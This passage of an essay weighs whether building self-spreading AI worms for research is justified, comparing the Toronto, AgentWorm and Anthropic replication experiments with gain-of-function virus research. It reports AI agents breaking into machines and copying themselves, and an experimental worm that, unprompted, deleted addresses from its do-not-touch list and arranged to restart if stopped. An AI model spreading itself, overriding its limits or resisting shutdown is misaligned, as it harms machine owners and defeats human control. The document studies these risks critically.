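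Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, a company specialising in security threats from AI, told the New York Times that there is usually a meaningful gap between what works in a laboratory and what does serious damage outside it. He said AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and their odd behaviour can set off alarms, but he expects them to improve. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mogensen that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Lie was not on the team, but he works at the same university as the team and gave feedback on the manuscript, so his endorsement is less independent than the others' comments.

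The New York Times also reports that security experts were not surprised that AI could tailor attacks to each machine. The worm confirmed what they already believed, so the demonstration was worth less to them.

They had good reason to expect it. Less than four weeks before the Toronto paper, the AI safety group Palisade Research published an experiment covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. AI agents broke into deliberately vulnerable machines, copied a model onto them and started working copies that could continue the attack. With Anthropic's best models, the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly raises the same objection to this experiment, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly", though he thinks the research is still valuable.

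The Toronto worm should get credit only for what it added to the Palisade result. It spread for a week through a more varied network, over as many as seven generations of copies, and it used a smaller model. The smaller model may be the most important addition. Experts who played down the Palisade result had pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would attract attention. A model that fits in 80 gigabytes of memory weakens that objection but doesn't remove it.

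### Anthropic's worm on cheap devices

The Toronto worm still needed at least one machine with a powerful graphics processor. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman looked at whether an AI worm could run on smart ovens and television boxes instead, where shutting down a data centre would not stop it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes an experiment in which researchers split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the whole model, but together they could run it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that rate, a thousand tokens, roughly a page and a half of writing, would take about 43 minutes.

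In the other experiment, a worm started on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. It had to find the other seven, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm spread to the whole network in four of five trials. None of the smaller models managed this. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

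Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, their instructions told the programs to spread, and the target machines did not ask for a password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also says that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman disclose all of this. According to Saxton, they describe the results as an upper bound because the machines required no password, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

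Kurtzer is right about the headline. The models small enough for cheap devices could not complete the spread, but a larger one did. Zhou and Freeman connect the two experiments with a forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They may well be right, but the evidence for that is the trend in small models' abilities, since the worm shows only what GLM-5.2 could do in October.

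The smaller models failed the experiment, so his complaint that the researchers engineered it to succeed is only half right. A success supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose somebody gives a 20% chance to the claim that a worm like this can spread through a normally defended network. If the claim is true, a test without defences should almost certainly succeed, say 95% of the time. But because the test has no defences, it might also succeed 60% of the time if the claim is false. A success should then raise the estimate from 20% to only 28%. For the narrower claim that the model can carry out the steps without defences in place, a success is close to conclusive.

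These probabilities are invented, but the reasoning applies equally to the Toronto worm. Both experiments are strong evidence that AI worms can work, and rather weak evidence about how well they would work against someone trying to stop them.

### Has anyone acted on it?

The argument also depends on people improving their defences after a demonstration. There appears to be no public example of a company or government changing a defence or policy because of the Toronto worm, the Fudan trials or Anthropic's experiments. Some changes may have been made privately, since the Toronto team briefed Canadian government bodies before publishing. Anthropic's report is also less than two months old, which leaves little time for a policy to change.

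On the day the Toronto paper came out, Anthropic said that it would share Claude Mythos with 150 more organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws. This was probably not a response to the paper, which did not appear until that night. Anthropic had also been sharing the model with selected organisations since April.

In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark responds to the Toronto paper by wondering whether people will have to release their own AI agents onto the Internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. If those agents entered computers without the owners' permission, this would be a release in the same sense as Morris's 1988 worm, but with better intentions. The history of that worm is a reason to be wary of this idea too.

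Part of the difficulty is that the Toronto worm, unlike AgentWorm, does not point to a specific fix. Anyone who uses OpenClaw can switch on the setting that stopped AgentWorm. The Toronto team recommends faster repairs, divided networks and repeated checks on who is using them. This is good advice, but security staff had heard it before, and the costly WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had already given them reason to follow it.

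Defenders could learn more from a working worm if researchers ran it against the defences they recommend, because people who have to spend money on protection mostly need to know what would stop it. Researchers could segment the network or switch on ordinary monitoring, then count how many machines the worm still reached. None of the 15 runs did this. The experiment therefore shows that the worm works on a network without these defences, and the claim that segmentation would substantially limit it remains a reasonable but untested prediction.

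Leaving out concealment was a sensible precaution, but it also makes the worm less useful for learning how to detect the ones that criminals might build. The worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, though Guan and colleagues warn that these traces come from how they built the prototype and that another worm might not leave them.

The team says it is working on countermeasures, and it plans to publish its test network so that other researchers can test defences. If they find a defence that reliably stops such worms, the case for having built the first worm will be much stronger.

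## Whether a safer experiment would show the same thing

A dangerous experiment is necessary only if no less dangerous method would teach us the same thing. People who defend risky research often show that we learn something from it and conclude that it is necessary. Gain-of-function research, for example, makes viruses more transmissible or more harmful. According to Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, its supporters call it necessary because it reveals important facets of disease and researchers can do it safely. Both reasons may be true, but neither rules out a safer experiment that reveals the same facets.

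In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) take their standard from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code requires that an experiment yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study".

Whether a safer experiment would show the same thing depends largely on what researchers want to know. If they want to know how their own worm behaves on their own test network, they have to run it, and by that standard every worm is necessary. But they might be able to find out in several ways whether companies should pay to divide up their networks. A safer experiment should count as showing the same thing if it would give enough evidence for the decision somebody has to make.

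### Four safer methods

Studying attacks that have already happened adds no new danger, and the victims and defences are real. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the Toronto paper, cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a Claude model carried out 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six decisions per campaign. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a report by OpenAI that, while it was training its own models with simulated tools, messages emerged that copy themselves into email and files. But attackers choose what to try, and the spying campaign used a large commercial model under human direction, so it can't show whether a small open-weight model could run a worm by itself.

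The next safest method is to test single abilities, as RepliBench does. Guan and colleagues tested copying this way by giving the worm administrator access to five kinds of machine, so that it did not have to break in. It started an ordinary copy in 93.8% of 32 attempts. The rate in the full runs was 88%, so the separate test gave a close but slightly high estimate.

Such tests cannot show whether the steps work together, which is where Zhou and Freeman's small models failed.

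A simulation can put measured rates together without letting anything spread. In the one by Zhang and colleagues, AgentWorm persists in the population if

*contacts per round × success rate > g / (1 − g)*

where *g* is the share of infected agents that owners clean up in each round. If owners clean up half, the right-hand side is 1. With five contacts, a success rate above 20% is then enough, and the lowest rate in the laboratory was 40%. With one contact, even the highest rate, 84%, is too low. So whether the outbreak lasts depends mostly on the number of contacts and the speed of cleaning, which the researchers assumed, and rather little on the exact success rate, which they ran the worm to measure. The simulation is useful precisely because it shows this. Somebody could count an agent's contacts from ordinary traffic, without any worm.

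Simulations can also leave out details that affect how an attack spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes an attack that spreads through shared files between AI assistants that have no direct contact. The researchers ran it on OpenClaw with invented users and documents. In groups of 30 assistants, 53% of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because most assistants seldom opened an infected file. A simulation that gives every agent the same number of contacts would not reproduce this pattern and would probably predict much faster early growth.

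The substitute most likely to mislead is a harmless marker, a trivial message spread in place of an attack. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents to work on a shared programming project and instructed one of them to spread an idea. A love of whales spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. The idea that AI should dominate humans did not, although it spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. A marker can therefore overstate how well a harmful message would spread, so its success rate is better read as an upper limit.

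The experiment also showed that testing a single hop can be misleading. When the first agent could reach only one other, the idea often reached that agent but spread no further. In longer chains, some ideas kept spreading but became much milder along the way. Anyone using a marker needs to follow it over several hops and check what arrives. Markers may still be good enough for testing some defences. Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune.

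A worm can do harm even if the message it carries is harmless. Morris's worm destroyed no files but still brought machines to a halt. A harmless marker removes even less of the danger when the worm is malware, because the worm still has to break into each machine to deliver it. Zhou and Freeman left out the break-in, so they learned only about copying.

### Predicting the Toronto result from its parts

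The Toronto worm's published counts allow a rough check on how far separate tests and a simple model could have replaced the experiment. In the 15 main runs, the worm made 954 attempts on machines, about 1.9 per machine in each run, and 306 of those attempts (32%) produced a new copy. Copies still reached 61.8% of the machines because the worm retried after failures.

Because each machine counts only once, multiplying 1.93 attempts by 32.1% has to give 61.8%, so the match is not a successful prediction. The number of attempts was itself a result of the run, much as the number of queries was for Morris. Someone who had only the separate tests would have had to guess it.

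If they guessed that the worm would try each machine up to *n* times, with the same chance *p* of success each time, the predicted share of machines reached would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The middle column below uses a *p* of 32% for every machine. The right-hand column calculates *p* by multiplying Guan and colleagues' takeover rate for each machine by the 88% success rate for copying.

| Tries per machine | Same chance everywhere | Each machine's own chance |
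|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 39% |
| 2 | 54% | 57% |
| 3 | 69% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% |

The real figure of 62% falls between two tries and three, so a forecaster who guessed either would have been roughly right.

But the middle column's assumption that every attempt had the same 36% chance of a takeover is badly wrong. The worm took over one machine in 15 of 15 attempts and another in 1 of 54. At a constant 36%, the odds of so few successes in 54 attempts would be below one in a billion. The worm made 310 attempts on the six hardest machines and succeeded in only 19, while easy machines added no more attempts once it had taken them over. This pulls the average down, so the middle column starts too low. It also ends too high, because trying again helps much less on a machine that the worm almost always fails to take over. The two errors nearly cancel for two or three tries, but they would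 not in a longer experiment.

Attempts also affected one another. For five of the 33 machines, the intended way in was a password stored on another machine, and copies of the worm shared the passwords they found. A researcher testing the worm on one of those five machines in isolation would have to decide whether to give it the password, and that decision would largely determine the result.

These calculations make the simple model look better than it should, because they use takeover rates from the full runs rather than rates measured separately beforehand. Separate tests would probably have produced a forecast of between half and three-quarters of the network, which is close enough for most purposes. But that forecast would have had to assume that the steps fit together and a captured machine goes on to capture others, because separate tests could not have shown this.

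A much smaller experiment could have tested that. With three machines in a row, the worm has to enter the second and start a copy there, which then has to enter the third. This would still be a working worm that needs containment, but it would have two victims instead of 33, and the researchers could stop after the second one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* offers some support for working up from small trials. It used groups of 3 to 12 assistants to estimate the chance that a chain of infection continues at each hop, which was 71% for the most resistant model and 98% for the least. In groups of 30, chains reached eight hops, which fitted the estimates. But there were only 12 of these larger runs, so this was not a demanding check.

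### Comparing experiments by what they are for

The dispute over gain-of-function research produced a more careful version of this argument. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Evans (2018) criticised a US rule that allowed funding for a dangerous experiment only if no safer and equally effective method could "address the same question". Evans doubts that the rule would exclude any experiment, because a different method nearly always answers a slightly different question. For example, which exact mutations let one laboratory strain of flu spread through the air is a different question from which mutations wild strains are likely to acquire, even if public health officials could use either answer.

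Evans proposes comparing experiments by the purposes they serve. He imagines one with a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. The expected benefit is 9 million lives, the expected loss is 100,000, and the net gain is 8.9 million. Judged alone, the experiment looks excellent. An alternative with the same probabilities would save 9.9 million people or kill 10 million. Its net gain is 8.909 million, so it is better by 9,000 lives, whether or not it answers the same question. (Evans gives about 9,090, but his figures yield 9,000.)

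The dangerous experiment would come out ahead if the safer experiment's vaccine saved only 9.8 million people, because the safer experiment's net gain would then fall to about 8.82 million. Someone who thinks a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion deaths should count for more than its average of 100,000 deaths will reject that conclusion, but anyone who accepts Evans's arithmetic when it favors the safer experiment has to accept it when it favors the dangerous one.

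A dangerous experiment often has a safer alternative, but not always. Evans cites an analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research.

Lipsitch and Galvani listed safer alternatives for influenza research: computer models of viral proteins, experiments on single proteins or on viruses that cannot reproduce, comparisons of natural strains, and work with seasonal flu, to which people have some immunity. Selgelid (2016) writes in *Gain-of-Function Research* that, in their view, funders should judge a dangerous study by its marginal benefit over safer ones.

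They also argue that we would often learn more from the safer studies. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, so a result from one strain may not hold for another. Mutations that helped bird flu from Indonesia and Vietnam spread between ferrets did not even give an Egyptian strain the expected ability to bind to mammalian cells. The safer experiments are also cheaper, so researchers can test many more variants.

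With the effort it took to run its worm 15 times on one network design, the Toronto team might have tested break-ins on hundreds of separate machines with different software and settings, and learned more about how widely the method works. Other questions can be answered without an attack. For example, companies could let someone survey how common ordinary weaknesses are on their networks.

Lipsitch and Galvani concede that fully understanding transmissibility will eventually require studying whole viruses. The same is true of worms, since spreading depends on the whole program. Their seasonal flu proposal suggests a compromise, in which researchers study a whole worm that can exploit only flaws made for the test network, so it would find nothing to infect outside. That could work for a worm with a fixed set of attacks, but it is much less reassuring for one like Toronto's, whose model works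 out new attacks as the worm spreads.

### When only a working worm will do

Supporters of working demonstrations have three good replies.

Defenders of building working attacks can point out that whole systems do things nobody planned. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, argue that experiments that add a function and observe the result provide especially powerful evidence, and credit them with helping to establish that genes are made of DNA. Without being asked to by its makers, the Toronto worm removed addresses from a list of machines that it was supposed to leave alone and, in two runs, arranged for a copy to restart if somebody stopped it.

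A test that ended after one set task could easily have missed this behaviour. A chain of three machines might well have revealed it, because the behaviour involved only a copy of the worm and the machine it was on or about to attack. Another surprise required many machines. In a run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, they had accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly. After 80 hours they tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one, which used the passwords to spread through the network again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* has a similar example. One infected file went on infecting assistants for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run, so wiping the assistants' memories would not have ended the outbreak. Defenders can use this finding, which testing a single assistant would not have revealed.

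The reply about unexpected behaviour therefore succeeds when the behaviour depends on many copies acting over time, but not when a short chain would have shown the same thing.

Another reason to build the whole worm is that more tests of single steps might not have persuaded people who had dismissed small models. But sceptics can discount a complete demonstration too, as Michael Agee did with the Toronto worm. A larger worm on the same undefended network would not answer his objection.

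Persuading people is also different from finding something out, and it would help to ask the people who have to decide beforehand what evidence they would accept. The reply succeeds if they would reject a partial test but accept the worm, and would then act differently. If nobody asks them, researchers can always appeal to an unnamed sceptic who wants more evidence.

The remaining reply, that a simulation contains only what its author put in, is true, but it justifies a worm only when running one could measure an input the simulation lacks. AgentWorm's success rate was such an input, because no one could know how often real agents would obey the message without sending it to some. However, running AgentWorm on the researchers' own machines could never have shown how many other agents a typical user's agent talks to. Measuring an uncertain input also matters only if the result could change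 the decision. If owners should switch on OpenClaw's protective setting whether the worm succeeds 40% or 84% of the time, more trials to narrow the range are unnecessary.

All three replies lead to the same rule. Researchers should write down the decision they want to inform, use the safer methods first, and publish a forecast of what the worm will do. They should build it only if the remaining doubt could change the decision, the worm could remove that doubt, and the extra knowledge is worth the extra risk. If they do build one, it should be the smallest worm that could remove the doubt.

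By this rule, the Toronto team had good grounds for building some kind of worm. Tests of single steps had not shown whether a small model could put them together, and the team could not have settled that by calculation. Running the worm for seven days on 33 machines was harder to justify for that purpose, since a short chain would have shown that it was possible. The larger network would have been far easier to defend as a test of whether dividing a network stops a worm, because a worm with many machines to work from may find a route between the parts that nobody thought to test.

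## Gain-of-function research on viruses and what carries over

Even when building a worm is the only way to learn something, the expected benefit must be large enough to justify the risk, a requirement called proportionality. Virologists have argued about proportionality since 2011, when two laboratories made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. The dispute over such gain-of-function research is much older than the one over AI worms, and it has produced risk estimates, ethical principles and several rounds of government rules.

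### From the ferret experiments to the 2026 ban

People seldom catch H5N1 bird flu from one another, but it has killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States wanted to know whether the virus could evolve in nature to spread between people. Their teams each created a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model of human flu. Selgelid, in *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes Fouchier calling his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

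The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended that the teams publish their main findings without the detailed methods. Critics feared that the full papers would help somebody make a weapon. Supporters replied that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. The board later approved revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012. Because the board reviewed the work only after the viruses had been made, it could advise on publication but not on whether to make them.

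Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects, under the framework whose test of alternative experiments Evans criticised.

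The Covid-19 pandemic intensified the dispute. Some people suspect that researchers engineered the virus, while others think the evidence suggests it came from animals. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in 2020 that the pandemic had supported some arguments on each side.

A broader policy followed in 2024, covering both dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It required researchers to assess their work when they proposed it and throughout the project. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to *News & Announcements* from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. That same week, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy.

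The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. Agencies may no longer fund research that would give a biological agent any of seven dangerous features, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Recreating an extinct pathogen counts too. Projects that only might have such results need a recommendation from a single independent review board. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-sciences grants for up to five years.

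Under a footnote to the policy, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society. They therefore have to judge whether the possible harm is proportionate to the benefit before they know whether the ban applies.

Much of the new system was still missing in early December 2026. The review board was due by 18 October and guidance for research institutions by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January. There appears to be no public record of either. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the projects it identified in 2025 stay on hold until it sets its own requirements. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts their number at 40. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

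The same article quotes Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, as saying that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, because much about how it will be applied is uncertain. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban covers whole categories of work that the country needs to deal with outbreaks.

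None of these rules applies to computer worms. The ban concerns biological agents and excludes most purely computational research. It also covers only federally funded work, and a company like Anthropic can pay for its own experiments. Anyone who wants similar rules for worms has to show that the reasons for restricting virus research apply to worms too.

### Multiplying a chance by a harm

The simplest test of proportionality compares an experiment's expected benefit with its expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose an escaped worm would cause $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya. The expected loss is $100,000 if the chance of escape is 1 in 100,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 1,000. An experiment worth $1 million to defenders would pass the test in the first case and fail it in the second. These odds are invented,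 but in practice someone inspecting the laboratory might not be able to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, did this calculation for flu experiments like Fouchier's. They started from four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They estimated a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year one laboratory does such work.

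A flu pandemic infects 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the article's estimate uses a fatality rate of 1% to 60% among those infected. With seven billion people, that means between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article as first published gives 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the 2 million does not follow from its inputs.) The article's expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, and even the low end is an enormous harm to risk for a year of one laboratory's work.

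Fouchier used the same data and concluded that work like his would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, according to a summary by Daniel Rozell that Selgelid quotes. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. For a pandemic that killed a billion people, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies at least 100,000 expected deaths a year, while Fouchier's implies one every 33 years.

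The gap seems to come mostly from how much each side thinks precautions reduce the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the general record of US laboratories, while Fouchier allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, where staff had been vaccinated against H5N1. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that such precautions could make their figures too high. They say the figures could also be too low, because other countries may have weaker standards and the total counts only deaths.

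Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can easily produce a tiny probability of an accident. If an accident requires five safeguards to fail, and each fails independently one time in a hundred, the probability is 1 in 10 billion. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single mistake that disables all five. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a million times higher, and making each safeguard more reliable would hardly reduce it. The Toronto team's accident with the administrator passwords shows what such a mistake might look like.

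The accident record doesn't settle the argument either. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of possible releases in the United States between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. That is reassuring, but with only eleven infections, the true chance of spread could still be as high as 24% per infection. Accidents with other pathogens are also a poor guide to the risk from a flu strain that spreads easily.

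The US government paid Gryphon Scientific for a fuller assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the risk of an accidental pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for all such research in the United States, not for each laboratory. The upper figure is still fifty times the lower. The same paper multiplies Gryphon's figures by eight to allow for deliberate misuse and research in other countries, so the estimate depends heavily on what it includes. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on preventing laboratory accidents.

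Disagreement on this scale would matter less if the benefits usually far exceeded the risks. Selgelid invents an example in which they are close. Without a gain-of-function study, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. The study has a 50% chance of producing measures that would cut the deaths in a natural pandemic to 40 million, but it adds a 1.1% chance of a pandemic caused by an accident or misuse. The expected toll with the study is 9.66 million, so in this example it should go ahead.

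Accidents and misuse contribute 2.66 million of those expected deaths. If they were 13% more likely than Selgelid assumes, the total would pass 10 million and the answer would change. Experts disagree by a factor of millions, so they cannot use this method to decide such a close case.

Selgelid also doubts that we should always choose the option with the best average outcome. The worst outcome of the study is 2.5 billion deaths, compared with 100 million if nobody does it, and a cautious person might refuse for that reason alone. But always avoiding the worst possible outcome is too cautious, because it would rule out a study with huge benefits over a tiny chance of a slightly worse disaster. Selgelid concludes that people can reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, and that public policy should reflect the public's attitude to risk.

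We can still use expected loss to work out how low the escape risk must be. With a benefit of $1 million and a possible harm of $10 billion, the experiment breaks even at an escape risk of 1 in 10,000, so its supporters need to show that the risk is lower than that. They can't show this from a clean record alone, because they would need about 30,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident. The Toronto team's 15 main runs, taken alone, are compatible with an escape risk of up to 18% per run. Supporters therefore have to base their case on how the researchers built the test network.

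### Two ethical frameworks applied to a worm

In *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) argue that rules written to protect the subjects of medical experiments should also apply to research that endangers the public. They draw three conditions from the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics. The research must benefit society, the same benefit must not be achievable through safer research, and the expected benefit must exceed the expected risk.

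Extending the rules in this way is reasonable because the owner of a computer that an escaped worm might reach has not agreed to take part and cannot leave, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial. The Belmont Report also requires informed consent, but no researcher could ask everyone whom a virus or a worm might harm. Selgelid suggests seeking the community's consent instead, through public deliberation.

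He also discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that people may impose a risk on somebody if the risk belongs to a fair system that works to that person's advantage. For example, we let strangers drive past our homes without asking us, though they might hit us, because nearly everyone gains from a system that allows driving. Careful security research could meet this standard, since it probably makes most computer users safer, but a system that let anyone release a worm to make a point would not.

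Selgelid's own framework has eight principles. He treats each as a matter of degree, so an experiment can do better or worse on it. Applied to worms, they come to this:

| Principle | A worm experiment is more acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | The question is important |
| Proportionality | It will probably answer the question and do more good than harm |
| Minimisation of risks | No safer study would do as well, and the researchers have reduced the remaining risk |
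| Manageability of risks | Defenders could cope with an escape |
| Justice | The people at risk also benefit, and anyone harmed receives compensation |
| Good governance | The decision reflects the values of the public |
| Evidence | Good data support the estimates of risk and benefit |
| International outlook | Other countries have had a say and accept the work |

AgentWorm does well on several of these. Owners of OpenClaw needed to know whether its protective setting worked, and the trials gave a clear answer. The same setting would also have helped contain an escaped copy. The Toronto team's question was just as important, but their worm would be harder to control outside the laboratory because it could look for another way in when an owner closed one.

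Proportionality is a problem for both kinds of research, because scientists tend to assume that somebody will use their results. Lipsitch and Inglesby could find no effect of the ferret experiments on governments' preparations for H5N1. Some countries that were already stockpiling vaccines continued to do so. Peter Palese, a prominent flu researcher who had doubted the threat, still considered the question open afterwards, because ferrets are an imperfect guide to people. The Toronto worm has had a similar reception so far.

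Defenders of the ferret experiments can answer that knowledge is a benefit even if nobody acts on it immediately. Casadevall and his co-authors argued that only such an experiment could show with certainty that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Evans replied, in an exchange that Selgelid describes, that they needed to say whether they valued this knowledge for its own sake or for its uses. The value of a worm built as a warning lies almost entirely in what people do with the knowledge, so it achieves little if nobody acts.

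Worm builders rarely discuss compensation for the people their worms might harm. The 1988 Morris worm cost some sites more than $53,000, over five times Morris's fine. A laboratory could promise in advance to pay for any damage and buy insurance to back that promise. No university could cover $10 billion in damage, but even limited insurance would help, because an insurer has no reason to accept an estimate that understates the risk.

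Selgelid quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who calls it unethical to put so many members of the public at risk while consulting only scientists. The point also applies across borders. The Toronto team sensibly briefed Canadian government bodies, but a worm that escaped in Toronto would not stay in Canada, just as NotPetya did not stay in Ukraine.

The evidence about accidents is worse for worms than for viruses. Virologists can at least argue over 639 reports, but there seems to be no comparable register for experimental malware. The Toronto team published an account of their mistake with the passwords and of the copy they missed when trying to stop the worm. If every group did that, people could eventually base risk estimates on a record of accidents instead of on confidence in their own laboratories.

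The two frameworks can lead to different judgments of the same experiment. If the aim was only to show that a small model could run a worm, the Toronto worm fails the second condition of Evans and colleagues, because a short chain of machines would probably have been enough. Under Selgelid's principles, it does poorly on minimising risk, but the importance of the question and the sealed network could make up for that.

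Selgelid avoids strict conditions because he doubts that there are clear thresholds, and because strength in one respect may compensate for weakness in another. He has a point, especially when a committee is comparing several designs. But strict conditions are safer for deciding whether to run an experiment, because researchers who judge their own proposals can nearly always find a strength to set against a weakness. A team that could use a less dangerous method should have to do so, however interesting its question is.

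### Where worms and viruses differ

Comparing self-spreading attacks with biological viruses is useful because both can copy themselves and harm people who never agreed to the experiment. A laboratory that loses control of either can't easily regain it.

One argument from the virus dispute applies almost unchanged to the Toronto worm. Critics said the ferret experiments were less useful because their results might not apply to people. Imperiale and Casadevall replied, as Selgelid reports, that if they didn't, the viruses would also be less dangerous. Someone could similarly argue that if the worm proves little about real companies because FakeCorp had no defences, it should also do little damage if it escapes.

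This is only partly right. The result is useful to most companies only if it holds for networks like theirs, but an escaped worm could do damage if there were enough badly protected networks anywhere. If one company in a thousand resembled FakeCorp, the other 999 would learn little from the experiment, but the worm could still find many victims.

The most hopeful difference is that owners can patch software. A developer may be able to release a patch within days, and a patched machine is safe from that attack. But many owners install patches late or not at all, as in 1988 and with WannaCry, and an AI worm may find another weakness in the same machine.

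Researchers can also erase their test machines and start again, and a worm can't infect the people who study it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation begins with a laboratory worker who falls ill and goes home, so their 0.2% doesn't apply to software. A worm would need another route out, such as a forgotten network connection. Both advantages make a sealed experiment much easier to repeat.

The advantage disappears if somebody keeps a copy of the code. Making a virus from a published description takes a laboratory and skilled staff, whereas copying a program takes almost no effort and the copy works as well as the original. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon considered deliberate misuse of dangerous flu research about as serious a risk as accidents. For worms, misuse is probably the larger risk, and a perfectly sealed test network would prevent only accidents.

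Publishing a worm paper may also make the attack it warns about more likely. The ferret experiments were meant to find out what might happen in nature, where publication does not make flu viruses evolve faster. But the Toronto experiment was meant to find out what criminals might do, and criminals can learn from the paper. The benefit to defenders has to outweigh this risk as well as the risk of an escape.

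Deaths from a worm would usually be less direct. A worm could shut down a hospital's computers and delay treatment, for example, but most of the harm would probably be financial. If we count each death as a $10 million loss, roughly the value US agencies use to judge safety rules, a worm that does $10 billion in damage is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby's mildest pandemic, with 17 million deaths, is 17,000 times worse.

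Being safer than the most dangerous experiments in biology does not make a worm experiment safe enough. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the expected toll is about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year before rounding, which is more than the 1,000 deaths in the example. By that measure, even a worm that was certain to escape would be more acceptable than a year of the flu research they wanted to stop. A worm's expected harm has to be compared with its own expected benefit.

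### Which biological rules survive

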